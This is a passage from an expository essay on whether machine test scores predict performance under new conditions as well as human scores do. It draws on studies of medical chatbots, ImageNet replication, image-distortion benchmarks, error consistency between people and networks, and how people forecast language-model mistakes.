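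The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

Most of the failure to name the condition therefore came from the conversation, since the models could name it when given the full description. But they chose the wrong level of care nearly half the time even when given every fact, so better conversation alone would not have fixed that problem.

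The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. It would be unfair to blame all of this on the users, because patients also leave things out when they talk to a doctor, and a good doctor asks about what is missing. But the study had no group that consulted doctors, so it doesn't measure how much better participants would have done with one.

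Expert users don't guarantee a good exchange either. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports that physicians in a randomised trial reasoned no better with a language model than with conventional resources (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*).

The models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. No study cited here repeats it with 2026 models or reports a trial that tracked the health of real patients advised by language models. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that health authorities worldwide are already considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. A licensing score of 97% is a weak substitute for a trial with real patients, which would be the most relevant evidence for that role.

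## Image recognition when the pictures change

Researchers who altered medical questions rarely gave the altered versions to doctors. In image recognition, researchers have several times tested people and models on the same altered pictures, so the results can show whether a machine's accuracy falls faster than a person's.

In early experiments, a network's test record was a poorer guide to new conditions than a person's. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018) degraded photographs in twelve ways, for example by adding noise or reducing contrast, and asked people and three well-known networks to sort them into 16 categories. People did better under nearly every kind of damage. Networks that the researchers then trained on degraded pictures beat people on the exact kind of damage they had trained on, but did very badly on other kinds. Training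 on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't help a network with noise that changes every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to a person.

This is good evidence for step 4 of the argument, but people rarely see pictures like these outside a laboratory. The next experiments used ordinary photographs.

### The same exam twice

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. For about a decade, researchers ranked image models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. Paid online workers then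 picked out the pictures that showed a given class. The researchers matched the new test to the old one on selection frequency, which is the share of workers who pick a picture.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) reports how existing image-recognition models performed on new photos, collected by closely following the method used for the original ImageNet test set. A model should score about the same on both sets, but the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one. One of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

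Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are the model's error rates on the old and new tests. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures of the old and new kinds. The last bracket is chance variation from the choice of pictures, which is about one point either way with 10,000 pictures. The first bracket measures how far developers had tuned their models to the old test. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.11 points on the new one, whereas the latest models should have gained less and less on the new test if tuning were the main cause. That leaves the middle bracket, which measures an unintended distribution shift.

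A further experiment showed that a small change in how pictures are selected can cause a drop in scores. When the researchers used only the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. When they matched the original test's selection frequencies instead, models scored 11.8 points lower. Both sets came from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled ones from each.

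Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, then gave both tests to people. Together, the two studies test the argument almost directly. According to the argument, when a person and a machine have the same score, the machine's score is the poorer guide to new conditions. In these studies, people and machines took both the old test and the new one, and nobody chose the new pictures to be hard for machines. It is also possible to do well on the new test. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), people have checked the labels thoroughly, so an ideal model would lose little or no accuracy.

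Five people trained for the task using only pictures from the old collection. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from the old test and 1,000 from the new one, shuffled together. Many photographs show several things, such as a desk with a laptop on it, so the researchers accepted any correct label from both people and models.

| Candidate | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
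| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

FixRes, the best model, and person D had almost the same score on the old test. On the new one, the model lost about six points and the person about one. Person A is an even better illustration. She or he did worse than FixRes and AdvProp on the old test and better than both on the new one, so an examiner who went by the old scores would have ranked them the wrong way round. (The margin between person A and FixRes on the new test is small enough to be chance.)

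People did best on inanimate objects, where person C got 99.8% of the new pictures right and FixRes got 89.1%. People did worse on animals, especially dog breeds.

The study tested only five people, all of them authors of the paper. Three had reviewed the test pictures before, then avoided them for six months. The other two, D and E, had never seen the pictures, and each still lost less than one point. All five could consult a guide they had written and 100 sample pictures per class, and they typically spent 26 seconds on a picture. The study therefore shows that the skill of trained, careful people carries over well to new photographs, but it doesn't show how well a hurried or untrained person would do.

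### How much of the loss was real

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) argued that the new test's pictures were harder than Recht's group had meant them to be. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so a mediocre picture sometimes got a high selection frequency by luck. Raw search results contain more mediocre pictures than a finished dataset does, so matching the two sets on measured frequency let harder pictures into the new test. After correcting for this, Engstrom's group could explain all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point loss.

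That explains much of the machines' loss but not the contrast with people, who saw the same harder pictures and hardly lost anything.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the lower scores on new pictures to how answers are marked. The usual score accepts only one label per picture, but by their count about 48% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. They retested 315 models, which lost 6 to 14 points by the usual score. When any valid label counted, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. On a stricter measure that requires all the valid labels, they lost 0 to 6 points.

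Shankar and colleagues had already counted any valid label as correct, so this flaw can't explain the gap they found between people and models. But if 78 newer models lose less than a point, their accuracy drops about as little as the five people's did.

There is some reason to doubt that figure. Different teams relabelled the two tests, and if the team that handled the new one accepted extra labels more readily, its scoring was more lenient. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar and colleagues, using smaller samples and one set of reviewers, found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones, a far smaller difference than between 16% and 48%. The best models have probably improved since 2020, because losses are now as small as 6 points even on the usual score, but the 2024 study included no people for comparison.

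### Pictures unlike those on the web

The gap between people and models on distorted pictures was closing by 2021. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that the best models beat people on most of the distorted sets they tested. Some of these models had trained on enormous numbers of pictures from the web, where noise and blur are common, so they may cope with blur because they had seen it in training.

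Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by inventing six distortions that hardly ever occur online. *LAION-C* is named after LAION, a very large open collection of web images used to train many models. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and at the hardest, either people or a standard model can only guess.

Nineteen students sat in a dark cabin and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. They had two seconds to click one of 16 icons, such as a boat or a snake, so guessing would score about 6%. They could earn a bonus for high scores, and together they completed 11,400 trials. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with the highest score among the models that the paper lists in full.

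| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small unrelated photographs of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
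| Geometric shapes | Covers the object with circles, stars and squares | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the object with scraps of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best person still leads on mosaics, and leads by half a point on glitched pictures, which is effectively a tie. On the vertical lines, models are ahead on average, but people beat every model when the distortion is strongest. The best models win easily on the other three distortions, and an average person trails the best model on all six. Across the whole test, the best single model averaged 67.5% and the best human scores averaged 55.2%.

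This reverses the 2018 result and is hard to reconcile with the view that machines' accuracy collapses whenever pictures become strange. Two general-purpose systems of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored above the average person, at 54.1% and 50.2%. Today's systems have had two more years of development.

Some of the machines' lead may come from the background. At full strength the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models rely on the background that is still visible. This shortcut works here because the backgrounds are ordinary. People and models also seem to recognise objects differently, since they often fail on different pictures.

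The experiment may also understate what people can do, because a chin rest held each student's head 65 centimetres from the screen. Anyone trying to make out a mosaic would naturally step back.

No one can be certain that the distortions were new to the models, either. Li and colleagues measured how far their pictures lie from those in LAION, using the features that a network extracts. The distance was about 70, compared with about 40 for an older set of blurred and noisy pictures. Their pictures are therefore less familiar than the older set, but perhaps not completely new. For instance, the code for the glitched pictures follows a public program for making such images.

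Training on the distortions still helps a great deal. One model's accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0% after the researchers trained it on pictures with the six distortions. As with the fifty runs on a wet road, a developer can use this remedy only for a condition they have thought of.

### A straight line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a machine's score on familiar pictures often predicts its score on changed ones with surprising precision. This is a separate question from whether machines do worse than people on changed pictures.

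Earlier theory showed only that a model's accuracy can't change by more than the distance between the old and new data distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data could score anything from 65% to 100% on the new data. In practice, old scores have predicted new ones much more closely than that. Among 219 ImageNet models, the old score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on ImageNetV2. For 162 models that classify satellite images, the figure was 98.4%, even though the new images were several years newer and the researchers used each model's accuracy in its worst region of the world.

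The points lie on a straight line once the accuracies are on a suitable scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and u and v are the line's slope and height. Recht and colleagues offer a simple picture of how such a line could arise. Give every photograph a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and suppose that the model gets the photograph right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

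Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers the value in the brackets by the same amount for every model. If it falls by 0.35 (an invented figure), a model that scored 95% on the old test gets about 90% on the new one, one that scored 80% gets 69%, and one that scored 60% gets 46%. The better models lose fewer points, and the ranking stays the same.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a machine's test result is worth little in new conditions. Someone choosing between two models can often take the one with the higher score. A model's test score can also remain a good guide to how it will do in new conditions, even if it does worse there. On ImageNetV2, the models of 2020 did worse than people with similar scores, but anyone with the line could have predicted by how much.

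Somebody must test other models in the new conditions before drawing the line, though. Its slope and height vary from one change to another, and nobody can work them out from the old scores. On raw percentages, the slope was about 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. There is no line for a condition that nobody has sampled, yet people trust licensed drivers in that kind of condition.

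### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report failures. The worst involves models that check tissue slides from several hospitals for breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A new hospital that knew only the first figure could not tell how well a model would work on its own slides.

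Their theory suggests why, using a simplified setting in which a change of conditions moves the average picture of each class in a random direction. When pictures have a large number of dimensions, d, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction in which any given model separates the classes. The change therefore affects all models in much the same way, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. This result depends on the change being unrelated to what the models learned.

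A shortcut violates that condition. If some models rely on the colour of a hospital's stain and others don't, a new stain will make only the first group much less accurate, even though both groups scored the same on slides with the old stain. The tissue slides differ between hospitals mainly in staining and imaging. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides narrowed the spread of results at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it. The narrowing is what one would expect if stain were part of the problem.

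Sometimes the line slopes downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2023) found real data, including these tissue slides, on which models that scored higher on familiar data did worse after the change. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models. Zech's pneumonia networks fit the same pattern, since their scores in Indiana tended to fall as their internal scores rose.

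An average can also hide a downward slope for some of the pictures. Suppose that 80% of the pictures in a new test show cows in fields and 20% show cows on beaches (the figures are invented). One model gets 80% of the fields and 60% of the beaches right, or 76% overall. Another, which has learned to rely more on grass, gets 90% of the fields and 40% of the beaches right, or 80% overall. The second model scores higher both on familiar pictures, which are nearly all fields, and on the new test as a whole. A plot of new scores against familiar ones could therefore show both models on a perfect rising line, even though the second model does worse on beaches.

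Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) looked for groups like the beach cows in standard tests. Their method, described in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searches a changed test for pictures on which the better models do worse. In some tests, these were more than half of the pictures. A search for bad cases tends to find some, so the size of these groups depends partly on the method. But the groups often had something recognisable in common, which chance alone would not produce.

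The line is therefore most trustworthy for averages over mild changes and least trustworthy when a cue that models rely on stops working. A developer usually can't tell which kind of change is coming.

### From pictures to roads and wards

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared 204 models and found that those that coped better with artificial distortions often did no better on naturally different photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main thing that helped. A model that outperforms people on artificial distortions such as checkerboards may still fail on images from a new city or hospital.

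Driving and diagnosis also involve more than classifying pictures. In Tempe, the right label alone would not necessarily have saved the pedestrian. LAION-C required both people and models to choose one of 16 answers, so neither could get credit for recognising that a picture was unreadable. Tesla's software apparently failed to do this in glare and fog.

The five labellers in Shankar and colleagues' study apparently knew which pictures were hard for them and slowed down, while the networks used the same amount of computation on every picture. The labellers spent anywhere from a few seconds to 40 minutes on a picture. On the pictures that typically took a minute or less, about three-quarters of the total, each of the five was right at least 97.5% of the time on both tests.

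A radiologist can often take a second look in the same way. A driver at 45 mph has a few seconds at most, which is closer to the conditions in LAION-C. On that benchmark, the best models beat the best people on four of the six distortions.

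## Whether people and neural networks err on the same images

On the original ImageNet test, the network FixRes scored 95.5% and person D scored 95.7%. We can't tell from these scores whether FixRes and person D got the same images wrong. If they did, people could expect the network to fail roughly where they would fail themselves. If the network failed on different images, long experience with people would be little help in predicting its mistakes, even though the scores are nearly equal.

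Step 3 of the argument relies on people sharing a way of seeing, so that one person's mistakes are a guide to another's. Step 4 is the claim that nothing comparable helps with a machine. Researchers can test part of both claims by counting how many errors two observers share.

### Counting shared errors

Two observers, who may be people or networks, classify the same images. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one observer answered "cat" and the other "boat".

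Accurate observers agree on most images however they work, simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and their error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

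This is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to compare raters. It is 1 if the observers make exactly the same errors, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two observers each get 90% of 1,000 images right, so each makes 100 errors. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share 60 errors, each also makes 40 errors that the other doesn't. They agree on the remaining 920 images, so κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. If they share only 14 errors, they agree on 828 images and κ is 0.04. Raw agreement falls only from 92% to 83%, but in the second case the observers share few more errors than they would by chance.

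If two observers are equally accurate and each errs with probability q, the chance that one errs on an image the other got wrong is q + κ(1 − q). In the example, that is 60% or 14%, compared with 10% for an image picked at random. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for equally accurate observers as the share of answers that the second would have to copy from the first if the rest were independent.

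The measure is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. An observer who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 20% of the time must disagree on at least 60% of the images. Their κ can't exceed 0.12, even if the worse observer misclassifies every image that the better one does. An observer who makes no errors has a κ of 0 with any observer who makes some.

### Outlines, silhouettes and borrowed textures

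Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to people and networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer to a cue conflict image counted as correct if it matched the shape.

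Sixteen standard networks classified the same images, all of them convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, did too. These are some of the results for the cue-conflict images:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a person (average) | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person (average) | 0.068 |
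| CORnet-S and a person (average) | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People's errors overlapped a fair amount with other people's but very little with the networks'. CORnet-S was designed to imitate the brain, yet it made nearly the same errors as an ordinary network. On all three kinds of image, networks agreed with each other even more than people did. The highest agreement, 0.793, was on the line drawings, between two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and one with 18.

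Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also erred more like people on silhouettes, but on cue-conflict images and line drawings, a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs had no relation to its κ with people.

However, unequal accuracy explains much of the contrast. On the cue-conflict images, people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. Those accuracies limit κ to about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ can be much higher. Comparing 0.068 directly with 0.331 therefore makes the network's errors seem less like people's than the data can show.

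Ordinary photographs allow a better comparison, because people and networks both scored about 96% on them, so unequal accuracy can hardly explain a difference in their errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks still differed in which photographs they got wrong, and that recent networks' errors were no closer to people's than those of the older AlexNet. But only two people took part, and at 96% accuracy there are few errors to compare.

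The same study tested whether networks that rely on shape make errors more like those of people, who mostly rely on shape. Shape bias is the share of a network's decisions that match an image's shape, out of those that match either its shape or its texture. Some of the networks had been trained on images with altered textures, which made texture a poor guide to what the images showed.

| Shape bias | κ with people |
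|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

This fits the explanation that networks and people fail differently because they use different cues, but the size of the effect is uncertain because part of the rise in κ from 0.066 to 0.195 may come from higher accuracy alone. Shape was the right answer here, so a network that relies on shape also gets more images right. That brings its accuracy closer to people's, which raises the highest κ it can reach.

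### Training on more pictures

All the networks in the 2020 study had learned from ImageNet, so they might have made similar errors because they had seen the same pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested a wider range of models in their 2021 study, in which the best models beat people on most of the distorted sets. They ran 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on the same images. The largest training set had 940 million pictures, compared with about one million in ImageNet.

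People were more accurate than the models on five sets of images: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. On these sets, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, made some of the most human-like errors. On sketches, some models trained on very large datasets agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other, and their errors matched people's better than those of standard networks did.

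On the other twelve sets, where the best models outperformed people, the errors of more accurate models did not overlap more with people's. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but had a low κ with them.

Unequal accuracy could also produce much of this pattern. As a model that is less accurate than people improves, its accuracy approaches theirs, so its κ can rise. Once the model is more accurate than people, each further gain widens the difference, and it can look less human because it has stopped making some human mistakes. CLIP's accuracy was close to people's, which gave it an advantage on this measure over both less accurate and more accurate models.

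The people also saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing. This makes the comparison fair to a network that processes each image in a single pass, but we can infer less from the results about people who have time for a longer look.

Geirhos and colleagues propose that networks resemble one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. Their tests supported the resulting prediction that two copies of one design trained on very different pictures would have less in common than two different designs trained on the same pictures. A developer who replaces a network's design but keeps its training data should therefore expect many of the old failures to return.

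### Which differences survive

Published values of κ have often lacked confidence intervals, though the 2020 study gave them for its averages. Klein and colleagues show how to calculate the intervals by bootstrapping. The computer draws N images at random from an experiment with N images, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

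The intervals for a single comparison are wide. For the two observers who share 60 of their 100 errors, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.64. With only 160 images, as with the line drawings, it would be about 0.34 to 0.77. The other pair, with 14 shared errors, can't be distinguished from two independent observers, who would share about ten.

Klein and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2021 data confirmed the main result, that people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain. Each model's interval overlapped those of its immediate neighbours, so the reanalysis doesn't support most claims that one model is slightly more human-like than another. CLIP came first, but on Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, any of the top ten could have been second.

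These intervals cover chance variation in the choice of images. They don't remove the advantage that, as the same paper describes, pairs of people get from having similar accuracies. So the gap in κ between people and models is real, but how much of it reflects different ways of seeing remains open. Klein's group recommends an accuracy of around 75%, which leaves enough errors to compare, and at least 1,000 images per observer, which few experiments with people reach.

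### Difficulty as people experience it

Noise, blur and low contrast are measured in different units, so the settings alone don't show whether a blurred picture is as hard as a noisy one. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put the distortions on one scale based on people's accuracy, and also use this scale to define "out-of-distribution" for people.

They convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. The score of a distortion is then

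Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / spread for undistorted images,

where the spread is the standard deviation. For undistorted images, the mean was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy just under 90%, and the spread was 0.28. If everyone gets 70% right under some distortion, the converted value is 0.85 and the score is about −4.6.

The score measures difficulty, which isn't quite the same as unfamiliarity. For example, everybody has seen things in very poor light and still finds them hard to recognise. But the score allows a comparison of people and neural networks at equal difficulty, which earlier studies lacked.

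The researchers used a statistical method to group the scores into four levels, from undistorted or barely distorted images to extreme ones that people could only guess at. They compared 31 models with people on the two middle levels. For the overall comparison, they call agreement between people a ceiling "that no model approaches". On a separate measure of how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, several models came close to people on the milder distortions.

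The models that most resembled people varied with the difficulty of the images. Models trained on pictures and text together resembled people well on both mildly and severely distorted images. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other from the start. On severely distorted images, vision transformers were closer, and the convolutional networks' overlap with people fell to almost nothing under heavy blur and noise. A network's resemblance to people in good conditions therefore doesn't reliably carry over to bad conditions either.

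People's agreement with each other also declined. It was fairly steady across kinds of distortion when images were mildly distorted, varied more when they were severely distorted, and largely disappeared when the distortion was extreme. Xu and colleagues suggest that under mild distortion people get the same few ambiguous pictures wrong, while under severe distortion their errors depend more on the individual. This limits the support for step 3, because other people's errors are a good guide when conditions get somewhat worse but a much poorer one when they get very bad.

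This comparison reuses the 2021 human data, in which only four people saw each condition, so it doesn't independently confirm that people and models differ. The models range from older standard networks to CLIP and BLIP, which combine pictures and text, but include none of the leading general-purpose systems of 2026.

### Which wrong answer

Error consistency does not measure what an observer mistook an object for. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (April 2026), Caglar, Mediano and Lin examined confusions that go mainly one way, as when a network often calls dogs cats but seldom calls cats dogs.

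Sixteen categories make 120 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared how often each category was mistaken for the other. "Breadth" is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ at all, and "strength" is the average difference in those pairs. If 20% of dog images are labeled as cats and 6% of cat images are labeled as dogs, that pair has a difference of 0.14.

Across twelve kinds of distortion, people had a breadth of 0.71 and a strength of 0.04, compared with 0.54 and 0.14 for the networks. People's errors leaned slightly toward many categories, while the networks' errors were concentrated in a few.

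The most common wrong answers also changed more between distortions for the networks than for people. On a scale where 1 means that the same category attracts the most wrong answers under every distortion, people scored 0.73 and the models between 0.21 and 0.46. Someone who learned people's most common wrong answer from noisy pictures could often use it again for faint ones, but this would work much less often with a network. The result bears directly on whether knowledge of an observer's failures carries over to new conditions.

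The researchers then compared people with the models that rank as most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP. With all strengths of each distortion combined, the models had a breadth of 0.495 and people 0.923, or about 59 and 111 of the 120 pairs. So even a model that tends to fail on the same pictures as people may give different kinds of wrong answers.

The finding about strength is firmer than the one about breadth, because it also held for each person individually. Breadth rises with the number of answers, since more answers give more pairs a chance to differ. The human figures combine several people's answers, which may explain some of the difference between 59 and 111.

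Training networks on noisy or otherwise distorted pictures doesn't make their pattern of confusions human. Networks trained this way had weaker one-way confusions, with a strength of about 0.03, but the breadth of those confusions stayed between 0.50 and 0.58. On an overall index that combines strength and breadth, these networks looked just like people.

### Whose errors predict whose

To see what the κ values from the cue-conflict experiment mean for trust, suppose they still apply when every observer gets 90% of images right. Neither assumption is realistic, but together they let us compare the three kinds of pair at the same accuracy.

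| Pair | κ | Chance that one errs where the other did | Images both get wrong, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 | 40% | 40 |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 16% | 16 |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 74% | 74 |

The row for two people supports part of step 3. An image that defeated one person is four times as likely as an average image to defeat the next, so an examiner who has watched many people fail knows something about a candidate she has never met. The same experience tells her little about a network. (The true figure for the mixed pair may be higher than 16%, because unequal accuracy held down the κ of 0.07.)

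But the row for two networks counts against a strong version of step 4. Networks' errors follow a pattern, and one network's errors predict another network's better than one person's predict another person's. So although the authority lacks a long history of people like this candidate, it could use a history of networks like this one, at least if they learned from similar data. Once somebody has tested one of these networks in a new condition, the authority should be able to infer a good deal about how the others would perform in it.

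A low κ with people does not show that machines fail more often, because the measure corrects for accuracy. A network that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can both have a κ of 0 with a human observer. If the better network replaced the person, there would be far fewer errors, though some would look strange.

Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is more predictable in use and that its failures are more acceptable. They didn't test either claim, and the second is doubtful. If several drivers in a row look towards a motorcycle and fail to see it, the familiarity of their error doesn't make the rider any safer. A machine that made different errors would be better for that rider, provided it didn't make more of them.

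### When a person checks the machine

When two observers check the same image, shared errors are a disadvantage. In the table's example, a second person would miss 40 of the 100 images that the first person got wrong, while a network would miss 16. If the first observer were a network, a second network would miss 74 of its 100 errors, and an identical copy would miss all 100. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining several networks works best when the networks err independently. Because the networks don't, they say, combining them may be less effective than engineers hope.

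These figures hold only if one correct answer is enough. In practice, when two observers disagree, somebody has to decide who is right, and a false alarm from either may waste time or lead to unnecessary tests. Error consistency doesn't show whose answer would be accepted.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists found more cancers when AI software supported them. This result would be expected if radiologists and the software miss different cancers, but the trial wasn't designed to test that explanation. The software also marks suspicious spots, which could help a radiologist even if the two had similar weaknesses.

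The benefit also depends on the person forming a separate judgement. A radiologist who sees the software's answer first may be inclined to accept it, and then their errors are no longer independent. No study cited here measures how much of the benefit remains when people check networks in real work.

On the road, a driver supervising the software also has very little time to catch its errors. He may recognise a pedestrian that the software has misidentified, but he has to be looking at the right moment. That is easier if he can predict when the software is likely to fail, which is a different skill from seeing the road correctly.

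## How people predict a machine's next error

If human failures are familiar and a machine's are strange, people should predict other people's mistakes well but a machine's poorly. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict mistakes and checking their predictions. Measuring how much human and machine errors overlap can't answer the question, because a person can learn to predict errors she would never make herself.

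### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people judging a language model by a single answer. Participants, who didn't know which model they were judging, first estimated the chance that it would answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

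The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people follow when they revise their estimate after seeing an answer. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the chance people give model f of getting question x right after seeing its answer to question x′. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they were consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn the pattern. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time.

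People's predictions can be consistent and still be wrong. In one example, the model Llama-2 70B kept track of soccer players who swapped positions. This made participants more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

A better model can do worse in use, because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is right wherever the first is. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may also give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong.

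To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored each forecast as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the forecast, and α is the weight on errors. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives average scores for three of the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

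| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. A likely reason is that it got more of the first questions right, so people expected more of it, including on questions it then got wrong.

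The reversal is weak evidence by itself. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and the table has no margins of error. The forecasts came from BERT's model of people's beliefs, not directly from people, and the language models tested are now old. Still, α = 99 in the last column puts nearly all the weight on wrong answers, so each score is close to the average chance of failure that people would have given to the questions the model failed. That chance was below 40% for every model, so on average people would have expected each model to answer those questions correctly.

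### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a possible reason for such mistakes, which they call human projection. People may assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. If a task's difficulty is δ_H for humans and δ_A for the AI, someone who projects behaves as if the AI's difficulty were

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Such a person also treats a failure on an easy task as a worse sign than a failure on a hard one. That is sensible when judging a pupil, but it can mislead when the machine finds different things hard.

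The tasks were 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right and failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty. Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person.

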